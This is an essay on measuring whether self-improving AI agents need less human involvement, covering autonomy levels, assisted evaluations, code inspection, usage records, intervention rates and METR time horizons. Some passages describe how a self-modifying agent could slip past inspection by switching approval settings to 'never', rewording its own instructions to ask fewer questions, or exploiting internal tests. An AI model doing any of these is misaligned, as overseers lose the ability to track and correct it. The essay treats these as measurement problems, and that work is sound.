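# Measuring whether a self-improving AI is becoming more autonomous

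## Stating what would count as more autonomy

An AI system improves itself when it helps produce a better version of itself or its successor. The computer scientist I. J. Good wrote in 1964 that the first smarter-than-human machine would set off an "intelligence explosion" and leave human intelligence far behind. For decades people could do little more than debate the idea. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier AI companies now use their best models to help build better ones, and that each new generation takes on tasks that previously needed a person. Developers therefore have to judge whether a system needs less human involvement than the one before it, because that affects how closely people must watch it. Anyone measuring this first needs to specify what work the system is supposed to be more autonomous at, what it is being compared with, and what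 "autonomous" means.

### Agents, scaffolds and three senses of self-improvement

A language model becomes an agent when software runs it in a loop instead of stopping after one answer. On each pass, the model reads the state of its task, chooses an action such as executing code, and sees the result, until it meets a stopping condition. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, uses the term this way. The scaffold, or harness, is everything around the model that makes it an agent: prompts, tools, memory, and the code that connects the steps. Both people and the agent can open and edit the scaffold.

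Researchers use "self-improvement" to mean at least three things. In one, a model trains on its own output. In STaR (2022), for instance, a model writes out its reasoning on a set of problems and then trains on the reasoning that reached the right answer. The gain persists in the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, but the quality of the output the model trains on limits how much it can improve.

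An agent can also rewrite its scaffold without changing its weights. The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) edits its own code and keeps an archive of the resulting agents. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) point out in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that even this system depends on external benchmarks and human-engineered criteria.

The largest "self" is a whole laboratory whose models help to build the next model. For example, Anthropic claims that its model Claude was writing over 80% of the company's merged code by May 2026. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models self-improvement at this level. Existing capability makes later research more productive, but only part of that potential gain survives the development pipeline, and it leads to greater capability after a delay. People may be involved at any stage, so the loop can strengthen itself even if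 no model in it works unsupervised. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that non-autonomous loops of this kind are arguably running already.

Self-improvement is recursive when earlier rounds improve the part of the system that proposes, tests and keeps changes, and later rounds work better as a result. Zhang and colleagues use a scale of levels for this and argue that no deployed system has convincingly reached the strong form.

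### Capability, reliability and permission

Autonomy is the extent to which a system does a stated piece of work, to a stated standard of quality, without human involvement. An unsupervised agent that produces work below that standard has not become more autonomous at the work, because it has not done what was specified.

If a coding agent normally waits for its user to approve each command, and the user switches the approval prompts off, the agent has more permission but the same model and the same capabilities. If the user had been approving every command unread, the agent was already doing the work alone. If the user had been catching errors, the output now gets worse and may miss the standard. Counting approvals would show a large increase in autonomy in both cases. Users make this switch routinely. New users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve everything automatically in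 about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, and experienced users grant more freedom than that.

If a stronger model runs behind the same approval prompts, the agent's capability (what it can do under favourable conditions) increases, but it still stops at every command because the scaffold makes it stop. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) rates capability and permission on separate scales. The Autonomous Capability Level covers what the agent can inherently do, and the Allowed Autonomy Level covers what its operators let it do. The first informs the second but does not determine it. Anthropic says its models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice, and calls the difference a "deployment overhang".

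Reliability is how often an agent succeeds at work it can do. If one agent fixes a certain kind of bug on nine tries out of ten and another on five out of ten, few people would let the second do it unsupervised. More reliability can even come from less autonomy. Early self-correcting systems had a model criticise and revise its own answers with no outside check, which worked badly on reasoning. Later designs tied the criticism to external signals, such as the results of running code, and had people audit the outcome, which Chen and colleagues describe as "a retreat from autonomy that improved reliability".

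According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. That paper draws on *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), which ties autonomy to how far an agent's design lets it operate without user involvement. Designers can set this level of independence separately from capability, so a test of autonomy should record how much user involvement the agent requests. *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior* (2024) cautions that an agent may behave more or less autonomously at runtime than its design states.

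Not everyone defines autonomy by human involvement. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) allows an autonomous agent to take outside input as long as it remains the main decision-maker. By that standard, trading programs on financial exchanges have little autonomy, because they rigidly execute strategies that people programmed. They would rank near the top if autonomy were measured by how rarely people intervene. Specifying the task resolves much of this disagreement. For example, a script that retrains a model every night is fully autonomous at running the retraining but contributes nothing to finding a better training recipe. Some disagreement remains, however. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) notes a "lack of consensus" on definitions and treats autonomy as continuous and multidimensional. If that is right, there may be no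 single answer to whether a system has become more autonomous when it has gained on one dimension and lost on another.

An agent may also receive no help and still need it. Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, asks when a learner can drop its teacher and be guaranteed to be right on every future input. In one example, the learner must discover a rule that looks at some of the last three binary digits of a number and returns 1 if an odd number of the digits it looks at are 1s. The true rule uses the last two digits. The learner asks about 3, 5 and 6 and gets the answers 0, 1 and 1. A rule that uses only the third digit from the right gives the same three answers but is wrong about the number 1. If the learner had asked about 1 instead of 6, the three answers would have been enough to identify the true rule. Lu also ran simulations in which a learner dropped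 its teacher once its predictions had stopped changing. In one condition, the learner's error rate was still above the 2% target when it dropped the teacher in 193 of 600 trials.

### Who runs the improvement

A system can do tasks autonomously without having autonomy over its own improvement. To assess autonomy over improvement, one has to know who picked each change to the system, who tested it and who decided to keep it. A coding agent may work alone for hours on a customer's software and have no part in its own revision, while a much weaker agent may control all three steps in a small loop that edits its own prompts.

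Chen and colleagues sort systems into three groups by who or what validates the changes. In the first, a person reviews each change. In the second, an automatic signal, such as a test suite, validates changes while people audit outcomes and control deployment. In the third, the system generates, validates and applies its changes with no human review, so the loop is closed. Nearly all of the papers they surveyed fall in the second group.

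Their closest example of a closed loop is A-Evolve-Training, which ran the whole post-training (the stage that refines a model after its initial training) of a model with 30 billion parameters. Over four rounds and several weeks, the system proposed changes to the data and recipe, launched the runs, read the evaluations and decided what to keep, with no human in the loop. It scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, against 0.87 for the best human submission, and placed 8th of roughly 4,000. The system took all three steps itself, but people had specified the objective and the space of changes to search. A claim of autonomy that leaves this out overstates the result.

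Control over the self-improvement process also does not guarantee any gain. Zhang and colleagues note that the gains from one well-known self-refinement method level off after a few iterations, and that models often perform worse after revising their own reasoning without external feedback.

### What it takes to observe a change

Someone who says that a system has become more autonomous is comparing two measurements. The comparison needs a defined property, a scale for it, two readings under like conditions, and an error smaller than the change. Each reading mixes the property with other things. Write it as the true value, plus whatever the measure adds or leaves out, plus the effect of the conditions on the day, plus random error. Subtracting the earlier reading from the later one gives

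observed change = true change + change in the measure + change in conditions + noise.

This equation is true by definition once all its terms are on one scale. The first term on the right is the only one anyone wants to claim.

Noise is the easiest term to handle. Suppose an agent finishes 50 of 100 tasks alone in March, and its revised version finishes 58 of 100 comparable tasks in June. The gain is 8 percentage points with a standard error of about 7, so the 95% interval runs from about −6 to +22 points, which is compatible with no change. With about 300 tasks in each round, the interval around the same gain would just exclude zero.

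Collecting more of the same data does not correct for changes in the conditions being measured. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that, between August and December, human interventions per Claude Code session among its own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The two figures together are better evidence of greater autonomy than the first alone, since fewer interventions with worse results would only show neglect. But the users and the product were changing too. The Decoder, reporting on the wider usage data, lists growing trust among experienced users, more ambitious tasks and steady product improvement as likely contributors to the upward trend. These factors may affect interventions in different directions. Harder tasks should increase them, which would hide part of a real gain in autonomy. Anthropic suggested that another change in its data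 might reflect users returning from holiday and moving from hobby projects to more narrowly defined work.

Partway through the A-Evolve-Training run, new candidates were pushing the system's internal development score to record highs while its external score stayed the same, so nearly all of the observed change was in the measure. The system detected this and began to count a high internal score as evidence against a candidate. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) identifies two ways fixed tests lose their meaning: the tasks and data drift over time, and improving systems exploit or overfit the tests. For the same reason, *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) calls on evaluators to separate real capability gains from artifacts of the improvement pipeline.

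The underlying issue is construct validity, the degree to which a measure tracks the property it is named after. A precise, repeatable measure can still lack it. For example, if a person specifies every change and reviews every line, the share of merged code that an AI writes can climb to 80% while the AI does no complete piece of work alone. That share may be an excellent measure of who types the code, but it doesn't measure autonomy. A constant bias would do little harm in a before-and-after comparison, because it cancels in the subtraction. The comparison becomes misleading when the measure tracks some other property, such as adoption of a tool, and that property changes between the two readings.

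### Whether the problem is open

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, put this question to a closed workshop in July 2025 with participants from frontier AI companies, government, academia and civil society. In the workshop report, Toner and colleagues judge existing evidence, including benchmarks, "insufficient for measuring, understanding, and forecasting the trajectory of automated AI R&D". Benchmarks favour clean tasks with clear success conditions over the messy ones that make up much real research. The report divides research work into four ascending levels: engineering, experiments, ideation and strategy. Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmark for the top two. Internal company records reflect real use, but they tend to lag behind events, and outsiders see only what companies choose to release.

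They also doubt that better data would settle the argument about where automation leads. Participants who expected rapid progress and those who expected a plateau could each explain away contrary evidence. For example, if models struggle to operate a mouse and keyboard, those expecting a plateau can attribute it to limited general intelligence, while those expecting rapid progress can attribute it to poor software tooling that will soon improve. The workshop also considered an account in which people keep finding new kinds of necessary work as AI takes over the old kinds, so humans stay involved however much AI does.

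CSET's finding of insufficiency covers something broader than autonomy. Its report counts any use of AI that accelerates AI research as automation, and deliberately does not separate helping researchers from replacing them. Automation in this sense can increase without any increase in autonomy. Others reach similar conclusions on related questions. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, write that existing data, mostly capability benchmarks, "may not reflect real-world automation". Chen and colleagues want auditable evidence of what a training loop is and is not improving, and find that this "has essentially no technical literature behind it".

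The opposing view is that usable proxies already exist, and some of its best support comes from the same researchers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task a model can complete. Toner and colleagues call these measurements "unusually helpful for medium-term forecasts" because the trend has been fairly uniform. Chan and colleagues propose metrics that companies could start tracking, including how researchers spend their time, how computing power is distributed and what AI systems have permission to do. They concede that no single metric tracks automation perfectly, so they use several to offset the weaknesses of each. For example, if AI use in high-stakes decisions and defects in AI-generated work both increased, that would be worrying in a way that neither increase would be alone.

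These positions conflict less than they seem to. A company's records can support the claim that it widened its agents' permissions this year and that its researchers spent less time checking the output, but the records alone are not enough to show whether the output needed less checking. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) proposes a more ambitious measure, a self-improvement coefficient, κ, meant to make claims of "self-improving AI" falsifiable. Such a coefficient has to compare a system with its earlier versions, so it needs a scale whose units keep the same meaning over time. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) face the same requirement in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* when they try to subtract human control from AI capability. Neither has an agreed scalar measure, and a numerical difference would need "fixed, commensurate definitions".

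## Measuring how much human help the agent needs

If autonomy means doing stated work without people, the natural way to measure it is to keep the work and the required standard fixed and count how often people help. But a bare count treats planning the whole job, taking it over halfway through, answering a question, clicking "approve", and reading a log without acting as the same thing. It also doesn't show whether the agent needed help, since people sometimes help agents that would have managed alone and ignore agents that needed it. We therefore start by separating the kinds of help.

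### Five roles for the user

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang rate an agent's autonomy by the role it leaves to its user. They illustrate all five levels with one example, keeping the model, tools and computer the same. At each level, the user asks the agent to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since ChatGPT appeared.

- At level 1 the user is an operator. The user plans and does the research, while the agent suggests search queries, summarises documents on demand and completes lines of code.
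- At level 2 the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the tasks between them. The user can take over the agent's share at any time.
- At level 3 the user is a consultant. The agent plans and does the work but stops to ask for expertise and preferences. The user can pause it and request changes, but may have no way to edit its output directly or take control.
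- At level 4 the user is an approver. The agent displays its plan without asking for comments, and contacts the user only when it hits something it can't resolve, such as a login screen, or when a consequential action needs a signature.
- At level 5 the user is an observer, who can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

The difference between levels 3 and 4 is subtle. A level 3 agent might ask what the user wants from the final report, while a level 4 agent picks a format and asks only whether it is acceptable.

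Only the user's role changes in the example, which illustrates Feng and colleagues' claim that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before every action, or let a weak one run unattended on simple, well-defined work. Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from "agency", by which they mean the capacity to form an intention and act on it. An agent that can only call a calculator has little agency, but it has a lot of autonomy if it runs calculations in the background all day without supervision.

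This is convincing as a claim about products, but it complicates measurement. A company could move its agent from level 3 to level 4 by deleting a consultation step, but, as with switching off approval prompts, it would still need a test to find out whether the agent needed that step.

The "user" in this framework may also be another AI agent. If one model proposes changes to a self-improving system and a second model must approve each one, the first model is at level 4 because it has an approver, even though no person is involved. Anyone who uses the levels to measure human involvement therefore has to count only the human users.

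### Testing with a helper on standby

Feng and colleagues propose finding an agent's level through an "assisted evaluation." A user helps when the agent asks, and the aim is to find the least user involvement the agent needs to succeed. An ordinary benchmark instead records how many tasks the agent completes alone.

The evaluator first sets a threshold T, such as completing 80% of the tasks, and runs the agent without a user. If the agent reaches T, it counts as level 5. If not, the evaluator repeats the tasks with a user who acts as an approver, accepting or rejecting proposed actions. If the agent still falls short, the user also answers questions and gives feedback, as a consultant would, and so on down the levels until the agent reaches T. The user logs each time they get involved, and the evaluator assigns a level by comparing the log with the descriptions of the five levels. To avoid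 running all five rounds for a level 1 agent, Feng and colleagues suggest starting at the agent's expected level and adding or removing help from there.

Suppose an agent completes 62% of the tasks alone, 71% with approvals and 84% when it can consult someone. It is level 3 at T = 80%, level 4 at T = 70% and level 5 at T = 60%. So a level means little without its threshold, and a developer who lowers the threshold between two versions without saying so can make autonomy appear to rise.

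The procedure also mixes how much help the agent asks for with how much it needs, and the two can differ. A user who waits for requests measures the first, and an evaluator who raises the involvement round by round measures the second. These amounts should roughly agree for an agent with good judgement about its own limits. But an agent that never asks would get no help from the user and fail, even where a little help from the evaluator would have been enough. An agent that asks about everything would look dependent when working with the user but might do perfectly well alone.

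*HAS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for people and agents working together, measures the agent's need for help separately from how it asks for help. Its rescue rate is the share of the agent's solo failures that become successes when a person takes part, which is close to a measure of need. Another score rates whether the agent's questions are precise, necessary and non-redundant, and a third rates whether it requests authorisation at sensible moments or bothers the user over trivial actions. An assisted evaluation that logged both requests and rescues would be more informative than one that reported only a level.

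The result also depends on who helps. An expert who answers a "question" by writing the solution has done the task. Feng and colleagues would allow an AI agent to play the user in simulations, which would at least make the help repeatable. They also mention that a user who can't follow very complex information may introduce errors that the agent would have avoided alone. More help could then make results worse, and a search that keeps adding help might never reach T. They describe the procedure as a sketch and report no trial of it.

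### Reading autonomy from the code

Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, score an agent from its code without running it. They read the orchestration code, the part of the scaffold that routes inputs and outputs between models, tools and people. Inspection costs little, can't cause an accident during the test, and might eventually cover large numbers of open-source agents.

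Their pilot used AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents. They score five attributes, two under "impact" (what the agent could do to the world) and three under "oversight" (how people can follow and direct it).

| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions (impact) | Conversation only | Preset tools | Runs any code |
| Environment (impact) | Sealed container with further limits | Sealed container | Direct access to the machine and the internet |
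| Orchestration (oversight) | Fixed sequence | Flexible, with a limit on rounds | No limit |
| Human in the loop (oversight) | Consults a person at every step | Consults on when to stop | Never consults |
| Observability (oversight) | Dashboard or explanations for the user | Logs | No logs |

Most scores depend on a named setting. For example, AutoGen's parameter for human input takes the values "always", "terminate" and "never", which correspond to the three scores for the human in the loop.

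Three researchers scored ten AutoGen applications this way. Seven never consulted the user as the table defines it, eight could run arbitrary code, and all ten kept some kind of log. The raters' overall agreement was 0.64 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.65 on the human in the loop but only 0.30 on actions, because developers can add custom tools or other frameworks that make the code hard to review.

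Only the oversight half of this score is relevant to how much human help the agent needs. A more powerful tool lets an agent do more damage, which is worth measuring, but the agent doesn't do any more of its work without people. Even the human-in-the-loop score is hard to interpret. An application can have one agent that talks to the user and a dozen others that never do. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that needs approval only after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that needs approval after each mouse click, and leave the question open. Feng and colleagues object that code inspection doesn't capture how user and agent interact, which seems right. The setting "always" shows that a person has a chance to respond at every step, but not whether the person ever changes anything.

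An agent that rewrites its own code creates a further problem, since a score describes only the version that somebody inspected. A system like the Darwin Gödel Machine could produce a successor in which "always" has become "never", and the old score would be wrong from that moment. Inspectors can answer this by scoring every new version, and because inspection is cheap that is a fair answer for changes to a named setting. Other rewrites would get past them:

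- The agent may write itself a new tool, or call another framework, that the inspectors' list of settings doesn't cover. This is the kind of code on which the human raters agreed least.
- The agent may leave every setting alone and reword its own instructions, so that it finds fewer situations worth asking about.
- If training changes the model's weights, the orchestration code may stay identical while the need for help rises or falls.

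Cihon and colleagues note that inspection can't capture adaptive behaviour that emerges only when the agent runs, or feedback loops in which an agent's actions change its environment and so shift its autonomy. Both limits apply to a self-improving AI, whose self-modification is one such feedback loop.

Their scores are more useful for judging whether an agent could rewrite its scaffold at all. To do so, it must be able to run code and reach the machine where the scaffold is stored, and a container blocks direct changes to that machine. Seven of the ten applications had the highest score on both actions and environment, so in those seven neither a restriction on running code nor a container prevented such a rewrite.

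### What people do when the work is real

Companies that run agents also have records of how people use them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the source of the Claude Code intervention figures mentioned earlier, uses two kinds of data. One is a sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running a command) from customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models. It covers thousands of customers but shows each action in isolation. The other comes from Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow whole sessions, in samples of around 500,000, but only for one product, which people use overwhelmingly for software.

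The first measure is turn duration, which is how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or is cut off by the user. The median is about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It rose smoothly, without jumps when new models came out, and Anthropic takes this as evidence that better models were not the only cause. It declined somewhat after mid-January, during a period when the number of users doubled.

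Turn length is a poor proxy for autonomy, as Anthropic acknowledges. One of its models has a fast mode that generates output 2.5 times faster. If a 45-minute turn consisted entirely of generation, this mode would shorten it to 18 minutes with the same human involvement. Turns would also get longer if an agent stopped asking necessary questions.

Approvals and interruptions are closer to what one wants to measure, but they support opposite conclusions about whether users give the agent more autonomy as they gain experience. New users choose full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, which rises to over 40% by 750 sessions. Yet users with around 10 sessions interrupt Claude in 5% of turns, and experienced users do so in about 9%. Anthropic's explanation is that people change how they supervise. A beginner who approves each action beforehand has little reason to interrupt, while an experienced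 user lets the agent run, watches, and steps in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but experienced users may also bring harder tasks, and people who reach 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start than those who gave up after ten.

A better agent may well ask more questions if users give it harder work. Claude Code stops to ask questions over twice as often on highly complex tasks as on very simple ones, and it asks more often than people interrupt it. In the customer data, however, the share of tool calls with some human involvement falls from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many steps. If so, part of the drop comes from people being unable to keep up. Both percentages are upper bounds, because Claude classified the tool calls and Anthropic found that it sometimes reported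 human involvement where there was none.

People also sometimes intervene when the agent doesn't need help. In Anthropic's breakdown of why people interrupt Claude, the most common reason (32% of interruptions) was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and in another 17% users found Claude slow, hanging or excessive. But in 7% users had received enough help to continue by themselves, in 7% they wanted to do the next step personally, and in 5% they had changed their minds about the requirements. In these last three groups, about a fifth of all interruptions, the agent may have done nothing wrong.

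Approvals have the reverse problem, because a person can approve a proposal without reading it. To detect this, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes checking how long reviewers take to approve proposals and how often they edit or reject them. It also describes a direct test, in which the evaluator inserts proposals that look harmless but are materially wrong, blocks them from taking effect, and checks whether the reviewer notices. If reviewers approve most of these proposals, the approval log is weak evidence of how much oversight the agent gets.

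### OpenAI's research intern

Claude Code's users mostly write software. For AI research, the main usage data on human help come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026). OpenAI reports that, by its own measurements, it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that does clearly specified pieces of research under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, choose which ideas and results to follow up, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release systems.

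The definition is mostly about the size of the task. It requires human direction but doesn't limit how much, so a system could qualify while needing frequent correction. OpenAI's agents do need frequent correction. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks that OpenAI estimates would take a human 4–8 hours involved at least one intervention. Success rates generally rose from January to July across several ranges of difficulty.

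On work that would take a person most of a day, more than half of the successes by OpenAI's agents involved someone stepping in. The agents therefore completed fewer than half of the tasks with a clear outcome unaided, however high their overall success rate was.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam takes further figures from OpenAI's chart. Agents succeeded without intervention on 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. He estimates that over the first seven months of the year, unaided success fell to 80% at a task length of about 15 minutes, and that July alone was about the same. He compares this with METR's estimate that one strong model, Claude Mythos Preview, succeeds at 80% of coding tasks that take people three hours. Naam concludes that real AI research is at least ten times harder than benchmarks suggest, though he admits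 that the comparison isn't like for like.

His reading usefully corrects the impression given by the word "intern", but the data behind it measure something narrower than he needs. Nobody can step in on METR's tasks, whereas at OpenAI a researcher is usually available, and an intervention counts against the agent even if it was unnecessary. If OpenAI's researchers behave like Claude Code's users, some of them interrupted because they had a new idea or wanted to do the next step themselves. The tasks that succeeded after such an interruption might have succeeded anyway. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a later post on the same blog, says Naam found that AI can automate only short chunks of the research process. But OpenAI's data show what agents did with researchers around, so 15 minutes is better read as a lower estimate of what they could do alone.

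The results may also make the agent look more independent than it is. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out the cases where the outcome was uncertain, which may well include the messier research tasks. Researchers also choose which tasks to hand over, and presumably they pick ones they expect the agent to manage. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, but this ratio measures how much people use agents, so it doesn't show how much help each agent gets.

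### When interventions fall from 20 to 10

Suppose a company's agent needed 20 interventions per 100 tasks in March, and its successor needs 10 in June. The company announces that the agent has become more autonomous.

It should first make sure that it counted the same thing twice. *Defining AI Agents* lists two versions of the intervention rate:

rate per task = (1/N) Σ hᵢ

rate per step = Σ Hᵢ / Σ Tᵢ

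Here N is the number of tasks, hᵢ records whether a person stepped in on task i, Hᵢ is the number of interventions on that task, and Tᵢ is the number of steps the agent took. If the new agent splits the same work into four times as many steps, the rate per step falls to a quarter even though the agent received the same help. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) uses a third measure, the ratio of mandatory human checkpoints to consequential decisions. This ratio can distinguish two systems at the same autonomy level, but it counts the help that the workflow requires, so a manager can lower it by removing checkpoints. A self-improving agent may reorganise its own steps and checkpoints, so the rate per task is the safest of the three measures.

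Even if the company used the rate per task, and a person never stepped in more than once on a task, the drop has at least four possible explanations. To compare them, suppose that March's 100 tasks consisted of 40 routine ones, with 2 interventions (a rate of 5%), and 60 hard ones, with 18 (30%). Each intervention rescued a task that would otherwise have failed. Another 10 tasks failed, 1 routine and 9 hard. So 90 tasks met the standard, 70 of them without help.

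The agent may have improved, so that it needs help half as often on both kinds of task. Or the tasks may have become easier, with 80 routine tasks and 20 hard ones in June, which at the old rates would produce 4 + 6 = 10 interventions. Or the users may have become more trusting and now catch only half of the mistakes they used to. Or the agent may have stopped asking for help in half of the cases where it used to ask, and guessed wrong.

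| | Interventions | Met the standard | Met it with no help | With no help, at March's task mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 20 | 90 | 70 | 70 |
| June, better agent | 10 | 90 | 80 | 80 |
| June, easier tasks | 10 | 95 | 85 | 70 |
| June, more trusting users | 10 | 80 | 70 | 70 |
| June, agent that fails to ask | 10 | 80 | 70 | 70 |

The intervention count is the same in all four June rows. The share of tasks that met the standard drops from 90 to 80 for the trusting users and the silent agent, which shows that quality fell in those two cases. The easier tasks still look like the best result of all, with half the help and better work. The last column corrects for the easier tasks by applying June's success rate on each kind of task to March's mix (0.4 × 92.5% + 0.6 × 55% = 70%). Only the better agent has a higher number there.

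The rows for the trusting users and the silent agent are identical, so we can only tell them apart by knowing who started each intervention. More trusting users make fewer corrections, while a silent agent asks fewer questions. An agent that asks less because it has learned which questions are unnecessary would keep its quality at 90, which counts as a real gain.

*Minimal Oversight* (2026), a mathematical model of delegated work, identifies much the same factors. In the model, an agent can run longer between human reviews when it gets better, but also when the required quality drops or the workflow becomes simpler and more predictable. Published usage data control for some of these factors. Anthropic's reported doubling in success rate covers only the hardest category of task, which guards against a shift toward easier tasks inflating the figure. The accompanying fall in interventions was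 averaged over all sessions, so such a shift could have caused some of it.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) combines help and quality in one measure, TCR@k, which is the proportion of tasks an agent completes successfully with no more than k human interventions per task. TCR@0 is the "no help" column of the table. With no limit on k, the measure becomes an ordinary completion rate, which measures capability. It was designed for agents that need human approval for actions a security policy would otherwise block, but it can be applied to any kind of help. If a company published TCR@0, TCR@1 and TCR@5 for a fixed set of tasks, readers could see whether a new version completes more tasks alone or only completes more with help.

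*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* turns the same idea into a curve, the "delegability frontier". The evaluator sets a target quality and a maximum allowance of interventions, then shrinks the allowance and records the best quality the system still reaches. The score is the share of the range over which quality stays at or above the target. With a maximum allowance of 40 interventions per 100 tasks, the March agent holds its 90% quality until the allowance is down to 20, for a score of 0.5. The June agent holds it down to 10 and scores 0.75. If the evaluator had started from an allowance of 100, the scores would have been 0.8 and 0.9. The June agent ranks higher either way, but the apparent size of the improvement depends on the maximum allowance the evaluator chose.

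Interventions can also fall because users stop giving help the agent never needed, and holding quality and the task mix fixed doesn't catch this. Suppose half of the 20 interventions in March were corrections to work that would have been fine, and by June users have stopped making them. The records now show 10 interventions, 90 tasks that met the standard and 80 that met it with no help. These figures match the row for a better agent, though the agent hasn't changed. Usage records can't separate the two cases, because nobody knows what would have happened in March without the help. The company could separate them with an experiment, either by running both versions on the same tasks with a helper who follows the same written rule each time, or by withholding help on a random sample of tasks. This is the main argument for something like an assisted evaluation, despite its flaws. With only 100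 separate tasks in each round, though, the 95% interval around a drop from 20 to 10 would run from almost zero to about 20.

### Why levels can't be averaged

The levels form an ordinal scale, which gives their order but not the distances between them, so they don't support arithmetic. Level 4 involves the user less than level 3, and level 3 less than level 2, but nothing in the definitions makes those two steps equal. The steps are also different kinds of change, with no common unit to measure both. Between levels 2 and 3, the user typically loses the power to edit the agent's work and take it over. Between levels 3 and 4, the agent stops asking for the user's opinion on the plan.

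The difference between two autonomy levels can be very small. Feng and colleagues imagine a level 5 agent that can earn money on its own and a level 4 agent that can't. A safety test that recorded only success or failure would rate the level 5 agent as more dangerous. But if the level 4 agent needs only a single click of approval to earn money, the risks are about equal.

In other scales, it is easy to see that the steps are unequal. Cihon and colleagues list several systems of levels side by side, including one from METR based on how long a task would take a person. Level 2 means several minutes, level 3 up to a few hours, level 4 a day, and level 5 a week or a month. The step from level 4 to level 5 therefore adds days or weeks, compared with a few hours at most from level 2 to level 3.

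Averages of levels are therefore misleading, and can even show a change in the wrong direction. Say an agent worked at level 3 on both coding and experiment design, and its successor works at level 4 on coding and level 2 on experiment design. With the usual labels, the average is 3 both before and after. But the labels are arbitrary as long as they keep the order. If the five levels are labeled 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6, the average rises from 3 to 3.5. If they are labeled 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6, it falls from 4 to 3.5. In all three cases, the successor needs less human involvement in coding and more in experiment design. Whether that makes it more autonomous overall depends on how much each kind of work matters, which the levels don't measure.

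Levels from different scales don't match up either. *Defining AI Agents* reproduces a four-step OECD scale on which a system that acts only when a human approves has "low-action autonomy", the second step from the bottom. Feng and colleagues put the level with a human approver second from the top of their scale, because their agent seeks approval only for obstacles and consequential actions, whereas the OECD's system waits for approval before every action. Somebody who goes only by the word "approval" could place the same agent near either end.

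Anthropic faced a version of this problem when it had Claude rate the autonomy of individual tool calls from 1 to 10 and averaged the ratings over groups of similar actions. Automated system health checks averaged 8.0, and retrieving patients' medical records averaged 3.2. Anthropic considers these scores more meaningful for comparing actions than for interpreting any one score. So it would be wrong to call the health checks two and a half times as autonomous as the record retrieval. Ratings of research tasks on Epoch AI's automation levels have the same limit.

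With ordered levels, an evaluator can still validly report the median level or the number of tasks at each level. They can also report that the share of experiment tasks an agent completes at level 4 or above, at a stated threshold, rose from 20% to 35%, because that statement depends only on the order of the levels, not on the numbers assigned to them.

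## Measuring how long a task the agent can finish alone

METR measures agents by working time, which has a unit, whereas autonomy levels only rank them. It gives an agent a task, leaves it to work without help, and has a program check the result. The tasks take a skilled person anywhere from a few seconds to more than a day, and that time is the task's length. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Since nobody steps in during a run, unnecessary help can't distort the result as it does in usage records.

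A task's length here is the time a person takes to do it. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR tracks its results, warns that a horizon is not the time an agent can act on its own. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent with a five-hour horizon might finish a five-hour task in one hour. An agent that runs unattended for five hours might also have spent four of them stuck. A horizon therefore can't be compared with the turn durations that Anthropic reports for Claude Code.

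### From human timings to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One three-second task is to identify which of four files is a shell script. A 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data between two formats, working out the conversion rules from examples. An eight-hour task is to write a much faster version of a tool that tests trading strategies.

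The measurement has four steps.

1. Skilled people attempt the tasks against the clock. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that took one person 1 hour and another 4 hours counts as 2 hours long. Where METR had no timings, as with 21 of the original tasks, researchers estimated the length.
2. The agent attempts every task several times (about eight in the original study). METR marks each attempt as a success or a failure. If a task has a graded score, METR sets a pass mark that represents human performance.
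3. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs between 0% and 100%, to the agent's success rate against the logarithm of the human time.
4. METR reads off the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

The formula for the curve is

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

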